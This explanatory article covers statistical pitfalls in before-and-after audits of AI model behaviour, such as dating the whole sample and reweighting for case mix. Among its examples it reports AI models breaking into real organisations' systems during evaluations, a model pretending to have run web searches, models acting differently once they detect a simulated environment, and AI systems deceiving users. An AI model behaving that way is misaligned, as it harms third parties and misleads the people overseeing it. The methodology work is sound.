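# Before-and-after comparisons in audits of AI model behaviour: why the sample must be dated as well as the failures

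## What does a before-and-after comparison of model behaviour need?

An audit of an AI model's behaviour examines the model's outputs. For a language model, which writes text in reply to text, the auditor reads the replies, or uses software to check them, and counts those that show some failure, such as a false claim or a biased decision. Developers change their models often, and the products around them even more often, so they and their customers want to know whether a given change made the failure rarer. A before-and-after comparison tries to answer this using outputs from before and after the change.

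A before-and-after comparison is easy to get wrong. If nearly all the failures an auditor has collected are older than some fix, the auditor may credit the fix with the improvement. Whether that is justified depends on how many cases, failures or not, the auditor examined from each period, and on whether the failures had already stopped when the fix was introduced.

### The basic terms

In a hypothetical example, a shop uses a language model to answer customers, and the model sometimes claims to have issued a refund when it has not. The shop rewrites the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. An auditor then examines 1,000 transcripts from before and after the change.

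Those 1,000 transcripts are the sample, all the cases the auditor examined, whether or not they contain the failure. A transcript with a false refund claim is a hit. The judge is the person, written rule, or second language model with grading instructions used to decide whether a case is a hit. The new system prompt is the intervention, the change whose effect the auditor wants to know. In another audit, it might be a retrained model or a filter.

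The failure rate for a period is the number of failures found divided by the number of cases examined (the denominator), with both counts covering the same kind of case. If auditors examine 50 transcripts from one month and find 2 failures, the rate is 4%. If they examine 500 and find 2, it is 0.4%.

### Re-running prompts and reading logs

Auditors mostly either run a fixed set of prompts on a model and repeat the same prompts later, or review the logs of real use.

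Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, took the first route. Language models from five providers read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied, in 216 combinations with 25 repetitions each, or 5,400 calls per run. One OpenAI model, gpt-4.1, received byte-identical prompts on 14 September 2025 and 14 September 2026. Its premium for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations of the amount invested. Nine such effects, tested jointly, differed between the two dates (p = 0.005), though none passed the strictest test alone. The prompts cannot explain the difference, because they did not change. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned this kind of audit into a formal statistical test with an adjustable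 tolerance for small changes. The test detected shifts in toxicity and translation performance using hundreds of prompts.

*Wink* (2026) is a typical example of the second route. It studies coding agents, which are programs that write and edit software for a user. Language models acting as judges searched 42,920 records of real user sessions for several kinds of misbehaviour and found it in about 29% of them. The team could calculate this percentage because it also counted the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

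A fixed prompt set keeps the questions the same, but they may not resemble what users ask, and the model may detect that they are a test. Logs record real use, but that use changes from month to month.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) re-ran past ChatGPT conversations by having a new model write the next reply to their openings, and counted the failures. After release, they counted the same failures in the new model's real conversations. The whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Predicted and actual rates mostly agreed well, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but the predicted rate was far too low for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, the predicted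 rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between the re-run set-up and the live product. A re-run can therefore give a misleading failure rate even when its prompts come from real users.

The logs excluded business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

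### Four dates

Every case has two dates: the run date, when the model produced the output, and the discovery date, when somebody found the failure. These can be months apart. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through the company's own test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The search covered 141,006 test runs and found six with such a break-in, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest incident happened in April, that the review began on 23 July, and that the company had identified all three incidents by 24 July. An auditor who filed these failures by discovery date would place the April incident in July, after any fix made in May or June.

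An intervention also has two dates, the day it was announced and the day it took effect for the users in the sample. Google released gemini-3.8-flash on 2 September 2026, but software that still requested the older gemini-3.7-flash by name did not get the new model that day. Google's changelog records the redirection of the old name on 8 October, as Facchini notes, and nothing in the replies showed the switch. An auditor who split this software's transcripts at the release date would count about five weeks of the old model's output as "after". Some changes are also announced months in advance. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down gpt-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

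The effective date of a change may differ even among users of one product. In April 2026 Anthropic explained a run of complaints about Claude Code, its coding agent. One cause was an instruction to write more briefly, which the company added on 16 April and withdrew on 20 April. Another was a change on 26 March that affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour (quoted in Willison, 2026). This second change did not affect users who never left a session idle that long, so 26 March does not divide their transcripts into before and after.

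To compare behaviour before and after an intervention, the auditor needs the date each case was run and the date the intervention took effect for that case. The other two dates are useful mainly as clues when one of these is missing.

### What the comparison is meant to estimate

Clarke, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data*, advise evaluators to compare the observed outcome with the outcome they would have expected without the intervention. For a failure rate, this gives:

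effect = (rate after the intervention) − (rate in the same period, had there been no intervention)

Once the change has reached every user, nobody can observe the second rate. A plain two-period comparison puts the earlier rate in its place. The resulting error is the difference between the two:

error = (earlier rate) − (later rate, had there been no intervention)

Suppose a failure rate falls from 6% to 2% after an intervention. A simple before-and-after comparison gives an estimated effect of 4 percentage points. If the rate would have fallen to 3% without the intervention, the true effect is 1 point and the estimate is 3 points too high.

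The plain comparison therefore gives the right answer, chance aside, when the rate would have stayed where it was. Five conditions together secure this.

- The auditor chooses cases in the same way in both periods. The *Wink* team had first worked from sessions that users disliked, and then checked how common the failures were outside that set. Had it taken its "before" cases from the disliked sessions and its "after" cases from ordinary traffic, the rate could have dropped with no change in the agent.
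- The composition of the sample stays the same, that is, the mix of users, tasks, settings and model versions. When Facchini gave the models pitches from six industries, the elite-university premium of a single model could differ by a factor of up to 2.7 between pitches. (Every model saw the pitches in the same order, so some of this may be change during the run.)
- The same judge decides, by the same standard. Williams and colleagues froze their grading instructions before looking at the new model's real conversations, and applied them unchanged afterwards. The candidates that *Wink* tried out as judges had different strengths, some better at avoiding false alarms and others at catching every case, so a swap between them could move the rate.
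- Nothing else that affects the failure changes at the same time. In the Claude Code episode several changes overlapped, each with "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", and Anthropic reports that their combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.
- The rate was not already rising or falling. In the ChatGPT data the failure rates often varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt during those months may account for part of that.

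The last condition is probably the one auditors most often take for granted, because a model that keeps its name appears not to have changed. Facchini repeated the September 2026 runs five weeks later. For three of the models, no difference survived statistical correction. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the elite-university premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the model name and sampling settings were the same. An auditor who had made a small change of their own between those dates could easily have attributed the rise to that change, possibly wrongly.

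Re-running fixed prompts meets the first two conditions almost automatically, and the third if the auditor keeps the same judge. It does not rule out a second change or an existing trend as the cause of a difference. A log review does not by itself meet any of the five conditions.

*AuditBench* (2026) contains a comparison that comes close to meeting all these requirements. The paper describes a collection of models with deliberately hidden behaviours, built for testing auditing methods. A scan of 11,060 transcripts found that some of the models also had an unintended flaw. After finishing their reply, they wrote the user's next message too. The team traced this to the examples used in one training method. On the same test, the worst-affected model showed the flaw in 66.3% of responses before the fix and 0.6% after. Two models without the flawed training, the original base model and one trained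 by another method, never showed it before or after the fix. Few audits of a live product have a known cause, so large a drop, and unaffected models whose results give no sign that the test itself changed.

### Why health research distrusts the plain version

Hospitals and public health agencies have faced this problem for decades, since they too change a routine for everyone at once and ask later whether it helped. Their methodologists call the design an uncontrolled before-and-after study when there is no comparison group that went without the intervention. Portela, Pronovost and colleagues (2015) write in *How to study improvement interventions* that this design assumes any difference between the two measurements is due to the intervention. They give as its drawback that it ignores trends already under way.

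Clarke and colleagues give the example of a service that coordinated care for older people. Patients spent fewer days in hospital after joining than before, and the evaluators counted this as a saving. But a patient may well have been invited because of a recent health crisis, and most crises pass. The fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high reading to be followed by a more ordinary one even if nothing was done to lower it. Similarly, if an AI developer writes a new system prompt in the worst week of complaints, complaints might fall afterwards even if the prompt had no effect.

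Outside events can also distort the comparison. Schmidt (2017), in *Randomised and non-randomised studies to estimate the effect of community-level public health interventions*, cites a handwashing campaign during the 2009 influenza pandemic, where the effect of the adverts was hard to distinguish from that of general anxiety. Schmidt places studies with one measurement before, one after and no comparison group among the designs likely to give weak or misleading evidence, and considers even the better uncontrolled designs suited only to large effects.

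Some evidence suggests that the bias tends to make interventions look more effective than they are. The 2023 review *Prospective application of theoretical implementation frameworks to improve health care in hospitals* found larger improvements in studies that compared a hospital only with its own past than in the few that had a comparison site. The reviewers suspected that existing trends explained the difference. Because the studies tested different interventions, this difference cannot show how much of any one improvement was not caused by the intervention.

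Clarke and colleagues still accept the before-and-after design where no unexposed group exists, or as a source of hypotheses. To improve it, Schmidt recommends measuring several times on each side of the intervention. Repeated measurements beforehand show whether the outcome was steady, and repeated measurements afterwards show whether it settled at a new level. With enough of them, the study becomes an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of the measurements before and after the change.

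## What goes wrong when only the failures are dated?

The shop's 1,000 transcripts run from January to June, and the new system prompt took effect for all customers on 1 May. The auditor finds 20 hits, looks up the run dates of only those 20, and sees that they all come from before 1 May. This looks like decisive evidence that the new prompt worked.

But the auditor has dated only the failures. Dating the other 980 transcripts as well shows that 960 of the 1,000 precede the intervention and only 40 follow it. The failure rate before 1 May was 20/960, or 2.08%. If the model had gone on failing at that rate, the expected number of hits among the 40 later transcripts would have been:

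40 × 20/960 = 0.83

An unchanged model would therefore have produced about one hit on average in the 40 later transcripts, and none a little over 40% of the time. Even if the failure rate had nearly doubled, to 4%, the audit would still have had about a one in five chance of finding no hits. The new prompt may have stopped the false refund claims, but this audit gives hardly any evidence that it did.

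### The share of hits and the share of the sample

The same reasoning works for any audit. Suppose the auditor examines n₁ cases from before an intervention and n₂ from after it, and the failure rate is p throughout. The expected numbers of hits are p × n₁ and p × n₂, so the later period's share of the expected hits is:

(p × n₂) / (p × n₁ + p × n₂) = n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

The rate p cancels out. With an unchanged rate, the share of hits in a period equals, on average, that period's share of the sample, whether the failure is common or rare. In the shop's audit, 4% of the sample comes from after the change, so about 4% of the 20 hits, or 0.8, should too. (The figure of 0.83 is slightly higher because it uses only the rate before May, while 0.8 spreads the 20 hits over all 1,000 transcripts.)

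The table applies the rule to three samples of 1,000 transcripts from a model that fails 2% of the time and never changes.

| Transcripts before | Transcripts after | Expected hits before | Expected hits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 | 40 | 19.2 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 960 | 0.8 | 19.2 |

The bottom row shows the reverse of the shop's error. An auditor who dated only those hits would find about one failure before the change and 19 after it, and might withdraw a harmless system prompt.

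If the failure rate does change, the two effects multiply:

(later hits / earlier hits) = (later rate / earlier rate) × (later cases / earlier cases)

An auditor who has dated only the failures knows how many occurred before and after the change. But the comparison is between failure rates, which can't be calculated without also knowing how many of the sampled items come from each period.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a real case in which the number of failures and the failure rate probably moved in opposite directions. They examined how often AI chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when US users came to them for support. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, their software found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A similar collection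 run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had 8 and 77, or 1 and 3 after the team removed duplicates and general commentary. Taken alone, these counts suggest that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

The team then estimated the denominators, mainly from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to about 12 million, and those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to about 4 million. The failure rate therefore fell from about 60% to about 33%, even though the number of failures grew by two thirds. These are rough estimates that extend one company's figures to every chatbot. In its uncertainty calculation, the team gave a weight of 59% to a falling rate with growing use and 10% to a rising rate, and left the rest undecided.

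### How samples become uneven

Few auditors would choose to examine 960 old cases and 40 new ones. Splits like this usually come from how companies store records and how auditors work through them.

Many companies delete logs after a fixed time. By default, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to monitor abuse of its API for up to 30 days. For Claude Code, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days as standard. It keeps consumers' data for five years if they let it use the data to improve its models, and for 30 days if they don't. Claude Code also saves transcripts on the user's own computer and deletes them after 30 days unless the user changes a setting, which Willison (2025) called a "nasty default behavior". An auditor who searched logs kept for 30 days on 30 June would find nothing from before the end of May, and so would have nothing to compare the new prompt with.

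When only some old logs remain, the sample contains too few old cases. Most of the failures found will then be recent, which can hide a real improvement or make failures appear to have increased. The remaining old cases may also come from an unusual group, such as the consumers who agreed to five years of storage. The deletion rule can also change partway through the period. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has normally kept transcripts from its desktop app regardless of age since version 2.1.248, while earlier versions deleted them on the usual schedule.

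Deletion has the opposite effect if staff saved the failures separately. Suppose a model handled 500 conversations in January and failed in 10 of them, a rate of 2%. Staff attached those 10 to complaint records, and automatic deletion later removed all but 50 of the others. The January rate among surviving conversations is 10/60, or 17%, so almost any later month will look like an improvement. Dating the whole surviving sample does not correct this, because most of the successful conversations are missing from it.

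Growth in use also produces an uneven sample. Mengesha and colleagues cite figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. If conversations grew in proportion, a random sample of all of them would contain about six times as many from the last month as from the first. More of the hits would then come from the later months, so failures would appear to be rising even if the failure rate were constant. If use triples while the failure rate falls by a third, the number of hits doubles. If use shrinks, the number of hits falls and an unchanged model appears to improve. Random sampling gives a fair failure rate for each month only if the auditor divides each month's hits by the number of cases sampled from that month.

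The order in which an auditor reads the transcripts matters too. If an auditor starts with the oldest, runs short of time near the end of April and then opens a few recent ones, the sample will be split much like the shop's, and the intervention will look better than it was. Reading the newest first and stopping early makes it look worse. An auditor who shuffles the transcripts beforehand can stop at any point and still have roughly the same mix of dates as the full set.

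Auditors also tend to search hardest around an incident they already know about. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents, the earliest from April, which it had found in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of a break-out by OpenAI's own models. Anyone who dated only those incidents might have looked for something that changed that spring. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, which the company disclosed on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. The larger sample had moved the apparent start of the problem back three months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The July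 post gives the number of runs but not their dates, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate a monthly rate.

The direction of this bias depends on when the known incident happened. Often the incident is the reason for the fix, so the extra searching covers the period before the fix and makes the fix look better than it was. If a failure after a release prompts the search, the release looks worse than it was. Dating the sample corrects for this if the auditor only read more cases from the more heavily searched period, but not if the auditor picked those cases because they looked suspicious, since such cases fail more often than ordinary ones.

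Hits from complaints are even harder to interpret, because a failure is counted only if somebody notices and reports it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for posts with screenshots or shared chats that showed AI systems deceiving their users or acting against their wishes. They found 65 separate incidents in the first month, which began on 12 October 2025, and 319 in the last, which ended on 12 March 2026, 4.9 times as many. To check whether people were just posting more, they also counted the posts that passed a looser first filter, which rose by a factor of 1.7, and posts that reacted negatively to AI in general, which rose by a factor of 1.3.

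Incidents therefore grew more than complaints about AI did. But neither comparison measures how often people used AI agents, and agents may have been doing much more work by March. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use, or greater attention to well-documented cases, could explain some of the increase.

Publicity usually makes a fix look more effective than it was, because developers often make changes while a failure is in the news, and complaints may fall once coverage declines. Users may also not have reported the latest failures yet. But if the developer announces the fix and asks users to report any remaining problems, complaints can increase even as failures become rarer.

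Public incident lists have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that AI incident databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an AI agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR collected them for a report on February and March 2026 and adds others as it finds them. The list is good evidence that such behaviour occurs and of how serious it can be, but a graph of its entries by month would partly reflect when METR was looking. The online essay *We should start looking for scheming in the wild* suggests dividing the number of flagged records by the total number searched, which would give a rate.

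### Reports of drug side effects

Drug regulators have long had to work with counts of this kind. The US regulator, the FDA, runs a database called FAERS, where patients, health workers and manufacturers report suspected side effects. The reports correspond to an auditor's hits, and the missing denominator is the number of people who took the drug. The FDA warns that nobody can use the database to calculate how often a side effect occurs. The agency does not receive a report of every case, and whether people report a case also depends on how long the drug has been on sale and how much publicity it has received.

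Researchers have named several of the resulting patterns. *Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders*, a study of cancer drugs, describes the Weber effect, in which reports increase just after a drug goes on sale and then decline. If a regulator adds a warning to the label during the decline, the warning will appear to have made the drug safer. Complaints about a new AI model might well follow the same course, with users looking for faults in the first weeks and then losing interest, so that any fix made a month or two after release would seem to work. The same study describes the notoriety effect, an increase in reports of a side effect that has attracted attention, and the ripple effect, in which reports about similar drugs also rise.

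The intervention can itself change what people report. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor* antidepressants in young people cautions that reporting may change after an official safety message. If reports fall after a warning, it could mean that doctors prescribed the drug more carefully, or that people now knew about the side effect and stopped reporting it. *Comprehensive Analysis of Ozanimod-Related Adverse Events Based on the FAERS Database*, which examines a drug for multiple sclerosis and bowel disease, concludes more generally that its proportions of reports cannot be used to compare countries, age groups or treatment periods.

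For some products, such as vaccines, researchers may know how many doses people received. Dividing reports by doses gives a reporting rate, which is an improvement but still leaves out unreported side effects. The shop is in a better position than most drug regulators because it has the 980 transcripts without a false refund claim and only needs to date them.

### Can hits alone show a change?

An auditor might object that the dates of 20 failures must count for something. They do, provided the auditor knows how the sample is spread over time or has good grounds to assume that it is even. From January to June there are 181 days, of which 61 fall after the change. Had the shop examined the same number of transcripts every day, about 34% of the sample would have come from after the change, and an unchanged model would have produced about 7 of the 20 hits there. The chance that all 20 would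 fall in the first 120 days is:

(120/181)²⁰ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 in 3,700. Twenty failures before and none after would then be strong evidence that the failure rate had fallen, though not that the fall began on 1 May or that the new prompt caused it. Auditors can count on an even sample if they re-run the same test prompts every day, but usually not if they read customer logs.

Knowing the dates approximately may be enough. If a fraction s of the sample comes from before the change, the chance that all 20 hits would also come from before it, with an unchanged model, is about s²⁰. This is below 5% when s is below 86%. The shop's auditor would therefore have had reasonable evidence of a fall if at least 140 of the 1,000 transcripts had come from May and June. Dating 100 randomly chosen transcripts would probably have shown that the real number was much smaller, since only about 4 of them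 would have come from those months.

Drug safety researchers sometimes defend trends in raw reports by assuming that under-reporting is constant. *Reported safety events from ultrasound enhancing agents*, a study of substances injected to make ultrasound images clearer, argues that missing reports probably did not affect its trends, because people were likely to have under-reported to a similar degree throughout. Constant under-reporting does cancel out, because if people report a tenth of all side effects in both periods, the ratio between the two counts is the same as if they had reported everything. But the number of doses does not cancel out, and the study acknowledges that it is unknown. The study also allows that the COVID-19 pandemic may have changed reporting habits. Mengesha and colleagues likewise rely on stable biases cancelling between periods, but they estimate exposure separately.

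When the number of cases examined from each period is unknown, another kind of failure can give a rough indication of it. FAERS researchers often calculate whether a side effect makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. An auditor could similarly date failures that the new prompt did not address, such as wrong delivery dates. If those failures also nearly vanish in May, the auditor probably examined very few cases from May onwards. If they continue while the false refund claims stop, a real change becomes more plausible. The comparison fails if wrong delivery dates became more or less common for unrelated reasons, or if the auditor searched harder for one kind of failure than the other.

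Hits can also mislead an auditor about which model behaves better. In July, Anthropic observed that, of the three models in its incidents, only the newest had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. The company thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but said it would need more tests to be confident. When it later restarted that model from various points in the same transcript, the model continued the attack in most runs. Anthropic also built a simulated version of one such task and ran several models on it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Because these rates take all the runs into account, they can support a comparison between models that the original incidents could not. Anthropic is cautious about applying them to real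 systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

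## Did the model change, or only the mix of cases?

After dating all 1,000 transcripts, the shop's auditor can calculate a failure rate of 20/960, or 2.08%, before 1 May and 0/40 afterwards. But the model is much more likely to make a false refund claim to a customer who wants a refund than to one who asks about shoe sizes. If a smaller share of customers wanted refunds after 1 May, the overall rate would have fallen even if the model had treated each kind of customer as before.

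Suppose the auditor also sorts the transcripts by the customer's first message. Of the 960 earlier transcripts, 240 open with a refund request, and 18 of those contain a false refund claim, a rate of 7.5%. Of the other 720, 2 contain one, a rate of 0.28%. (Sometimes the model offers an annoyed customer a refund unprompted and then claims to have issued it.) Of the 40 later transcripts, only 4 open with a refund request, perhaps because many of the winter's requests concerned unwanted Christmas presents.

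### The overall rate as a weighted average

For any set of groups that together cover the whole sample, the overall rate is the sum of each group's share of the sample times its own failure rate:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

In the shop's earlier transcripts, refund requests make up 25% of the sample and everything else 75%:

0.25 × 7.5% + 0.75 × 0.28% = 2.08%

With the later mix and an unchanged model, the same sum gives:

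0.10 × 7.5% + 0.90 × 0.28% = 1.00%

The overall rate would halve even though neither group's rate had changed. An unchanged model would then produce an average of 0.4 hits in the 40 later transcripts, rather than the 0.83 calculated from the overall rate, and would produce none about two thirds of the time. The absence of later hits is therefore even weaker evidence that the new prompt had an effect than it seemed when the auditor knew only the dates.

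The mix can also hide an improvement. Imagine a shop where refund requests grow from 10% of conversations to 25%, while the model's failure rate falls by a third in both groups, from 7.5% to 5% and from 0.28% to 0.19%. The overall rate rises from 1.00% to 1.39%. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. An auditor can separate the two causes by splitting the change in the overall rate into two sums, each taken over all the groups:

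change due to the mix = sum of (new share − old share) × old rate

change due to behaviour = sum of new share × (new rate − old rate)

In this example, the change in the mix of cases raised the overall rate by 1.08 percentage points, and the model's better behaviour lowered it by 0.69 points. Nobody could calculate these two effects from the overall rates alone.

### Reweighting to a fixed mix

To compare two periods fairly, the auditor can choose one mix of cases and apply it to both. For each period, the auditor multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of the chosen mix, then adds the results to get the reweighted rate. If the auditor of the second shop uses the later mix of 25% and 75%, the reweighted rate is 2.08% for the earlier period and 1.39% for the later one, which matches the actual fall of a third.

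If every group's rate changed by the same proportion, any mix gives the same proportional change. Usually the groups change by different proportions, so the choice of mix affects the result. The earlier mix is used to estimate how the changed model would have done with the old customers, and the later mix to estimate how the old model would have done with today's customers. Both are reasonable, but trying several mixes and reporting the most flattering one is cheating, so it is best to choose the mix before looking at the hits and to publish each group's rates as well.

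Reweighting needs enough cases in every group, and the first shop has only 4 later refund requests, which would count for a quarter of the reweighted total. A single hit among them would give that group a rate of 25% and push the reweighted rate above 6%, three times the earlier rate. With so few cases, it is safer to compare the actual number of hits with the number expected from the earlier group rates (here 0 and 0.4) and to acknowledge that the comparison shows very little.

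The groups also have to depend on something the intervention could not have changed, which is why the shop's auditor sorted transcripts by the customer's first message. Had the auditor sorted by whether the conversation ever mentioned a refund, a new prompt that stopped the model from offering unprompted refunds would have changed which transcripts fell into which group. Reweighting corrects only for differences the auditor has recorded. If the remaining refund requests in May came from calmer customers than those in January, the two periods would still differ after the correction.

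### OpenAI's goblins

A harmless case from 2026 shows how large the effect can be. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. At the time, ChatGPT users could choose a personality, such as "Nerdy", which added style instructions to the system prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

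These two percentages are enough to compare the rates. If the average number of mentions per response across ChatGPT is 1 unit, then:

Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 units

all other traffic: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 units

Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as other responses. If ordinary traffic had replaced the Nerdy traffic, the overall rate would have fallen by about 66% with no change to the model.

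OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins by GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the models then in use, dropped. OpenAI attributes the drop to the retirement, which fits the arithmetic. The model would presumably have gone on mentioning goblins at the old rate if given the Nerdy instructions again. OpenAI also removed the reward behind the habit and filtered creature words out of its training data, but those steps were meant for models still to be trained. An auditor who knew only the overall count might have decided that GPT-5.4 Thinking had lost the habit, particularly given those steps.

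The 66% figure is right only if former Nerdy users went on to get as few mentions of goblins as everyone else. They may have gotten more if, for example, people who picked that personality also talked more about fantasy games. An auditor with daily counts could check this. A fall much smaller than 66% would suggest that these users were still getting more goblin mentions than others, and a much larger one would suggest that the fall had a second cause.

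The intervention here was a change in the mix of cases, and ChatGPT's users did see fewer goblins, so it would be a mistake to reweight the sample to remove that change and then report no effect. The mix needs to be held fixed only if the claim is about the model, which probably stayed the same, rather than the product, which improved.

A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it. Losing the Nerdy traffic could only have lowered the rate, so it can't explain the rise. Some other shift in what people asked GPT-5.5 to do might have contributed, but OpenAI had also found evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt during training. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem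 without them. As mentions rose in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, because OpenAI knew which samples had the prompt and could track each group separately.

GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI traced the cause, and its training data turned out to contain many mentions of goblins. The drop in March was therefore weak evidence of what the next model would do.

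The same account compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 by personality, and PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* summarises the results. Mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality. They fell under Efficient and Professional. A shift of users between personalities could not have produced the rises within them, so the model's behaviour did change between the two versions, unless each personality's users had also changed what they asked. The size and direction of the change depended on the personality, and a company whose staff all used Professional would have seen fewer mentions with the newer model. OpenAI's first measurement, a 175% rise in the use of "goblin" across ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, is an overall figure, so it cannot be used by itself to separate a change in the model from a change in its users.

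### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Keeping the mix of cases fixed is not enough if the mix is unusual. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In one test, each version classified 500 numbers as prime or not prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many users already suspected that the model was deteriorating, and some news reports took the study as confirmation.

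All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% on this test, and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would have scored zero. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and ran the test again. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5, an older model, switched in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions mostly guessed and were about equally bad at the task, and that the models' usual answer had changed, with no evidence in the study of lost ability.

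Chen and colleagues then revised their paper, using 1,000 numbers, half of them composite. On this set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. They too found that the June version was strongly biased, calling about 99% of the numbers composite, and cited Narayanan and Kapoor's result as a similar finding.

If the March answers on the primes were the same in both editions of the paper, we can use the revised figures and the original 97.6% to calculate each version of the model's accuracy on each kind of number. The accuracy for any other mix is the average of those accuracies, weighted by the share of each kind in the mix.

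| Numbers in the test | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Every whole number from 1,000 to 20,000 (11% primes) | 73% | 89% |
| Composites only | 70.4% | 99.8% |

All four rows compare the same two versions of GPT-4. In the first, accuracy collapsed. In the third, which resembles a test of randomly chosen numbers, accuracy rose by 16 points, although the June version would have earned nearly all of its score by answering "composite" every time. The half-and-half test is the most informative of the four, because a program that always gives the same answer scores 50% on it, and the June version scored only 51.1%.

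The March version called almost all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime, but it was right about 70% of the time on Chen and colleagues'. The choice of numbers probably explains most of this difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed just by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites in the range, and about four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A model that checked for small factors and otherwise answered "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' set and fail almost completely on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The kinds of composites in the sample therefore mattered as much as the mix of primes and composites.

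Chen and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's fall in accuracy to a change in how it answered. When asked to reason step by step in March, it did so in answers averaging 638 characters, and its accuracy was 84.0%, up from 59.6% without the request. In June it usually replied with only yes or no, averaging 4 characters, and the request made practically no difference. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the logic mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven. Narayanan and Kapoor were not impressed by the March reasoning, which in one example listed every factor that needed checking and then declared the number prime without checking any.

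The revised results suggest that the March version could at least tell many easy composites from primes, which goes a little beyond guessing. They don't establish that the June version had lost this ability, since it hardly ever wrote out the steps. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, whether the model had lost an ability or only changed its behaviour may not have mattered to a company that relied on the old behaviour. Software can break when a model's behaviour changes, whatever the model could still do with another prompt. Zou, one of the study's three researchers, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

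The shop's auditor could make the same mistake. Suppose the new prompt made the model tell every customer that no refund had been issued. The model would stop making false refund claims, and it would be right every time in a sample that contained only customers who had not received a refund. But it would give wrong answers to customers whose refunds the shop had issued, and the auditor would find this out only if the sample included some of them.

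### When one user supplies half the hits

Real logs often owe much of their failure rate to a handful of users. In 2026 the research organisation Transluce used a language model as judge to look for two kinds of misconduct in 8,600 sessions with coding agents. Some sessions came from its own staff's work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset that keeps growing as its software finds new sessions. In one of the two categories, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases. If that user had stopped sharing sessions on the day an agent's developer released a fix, the number of severe cases would have dropped by almost half, whatever the fix did. (Cases from one user are also weaker evidence than the same number from separate users, so the usual margins of error are too narrow.)

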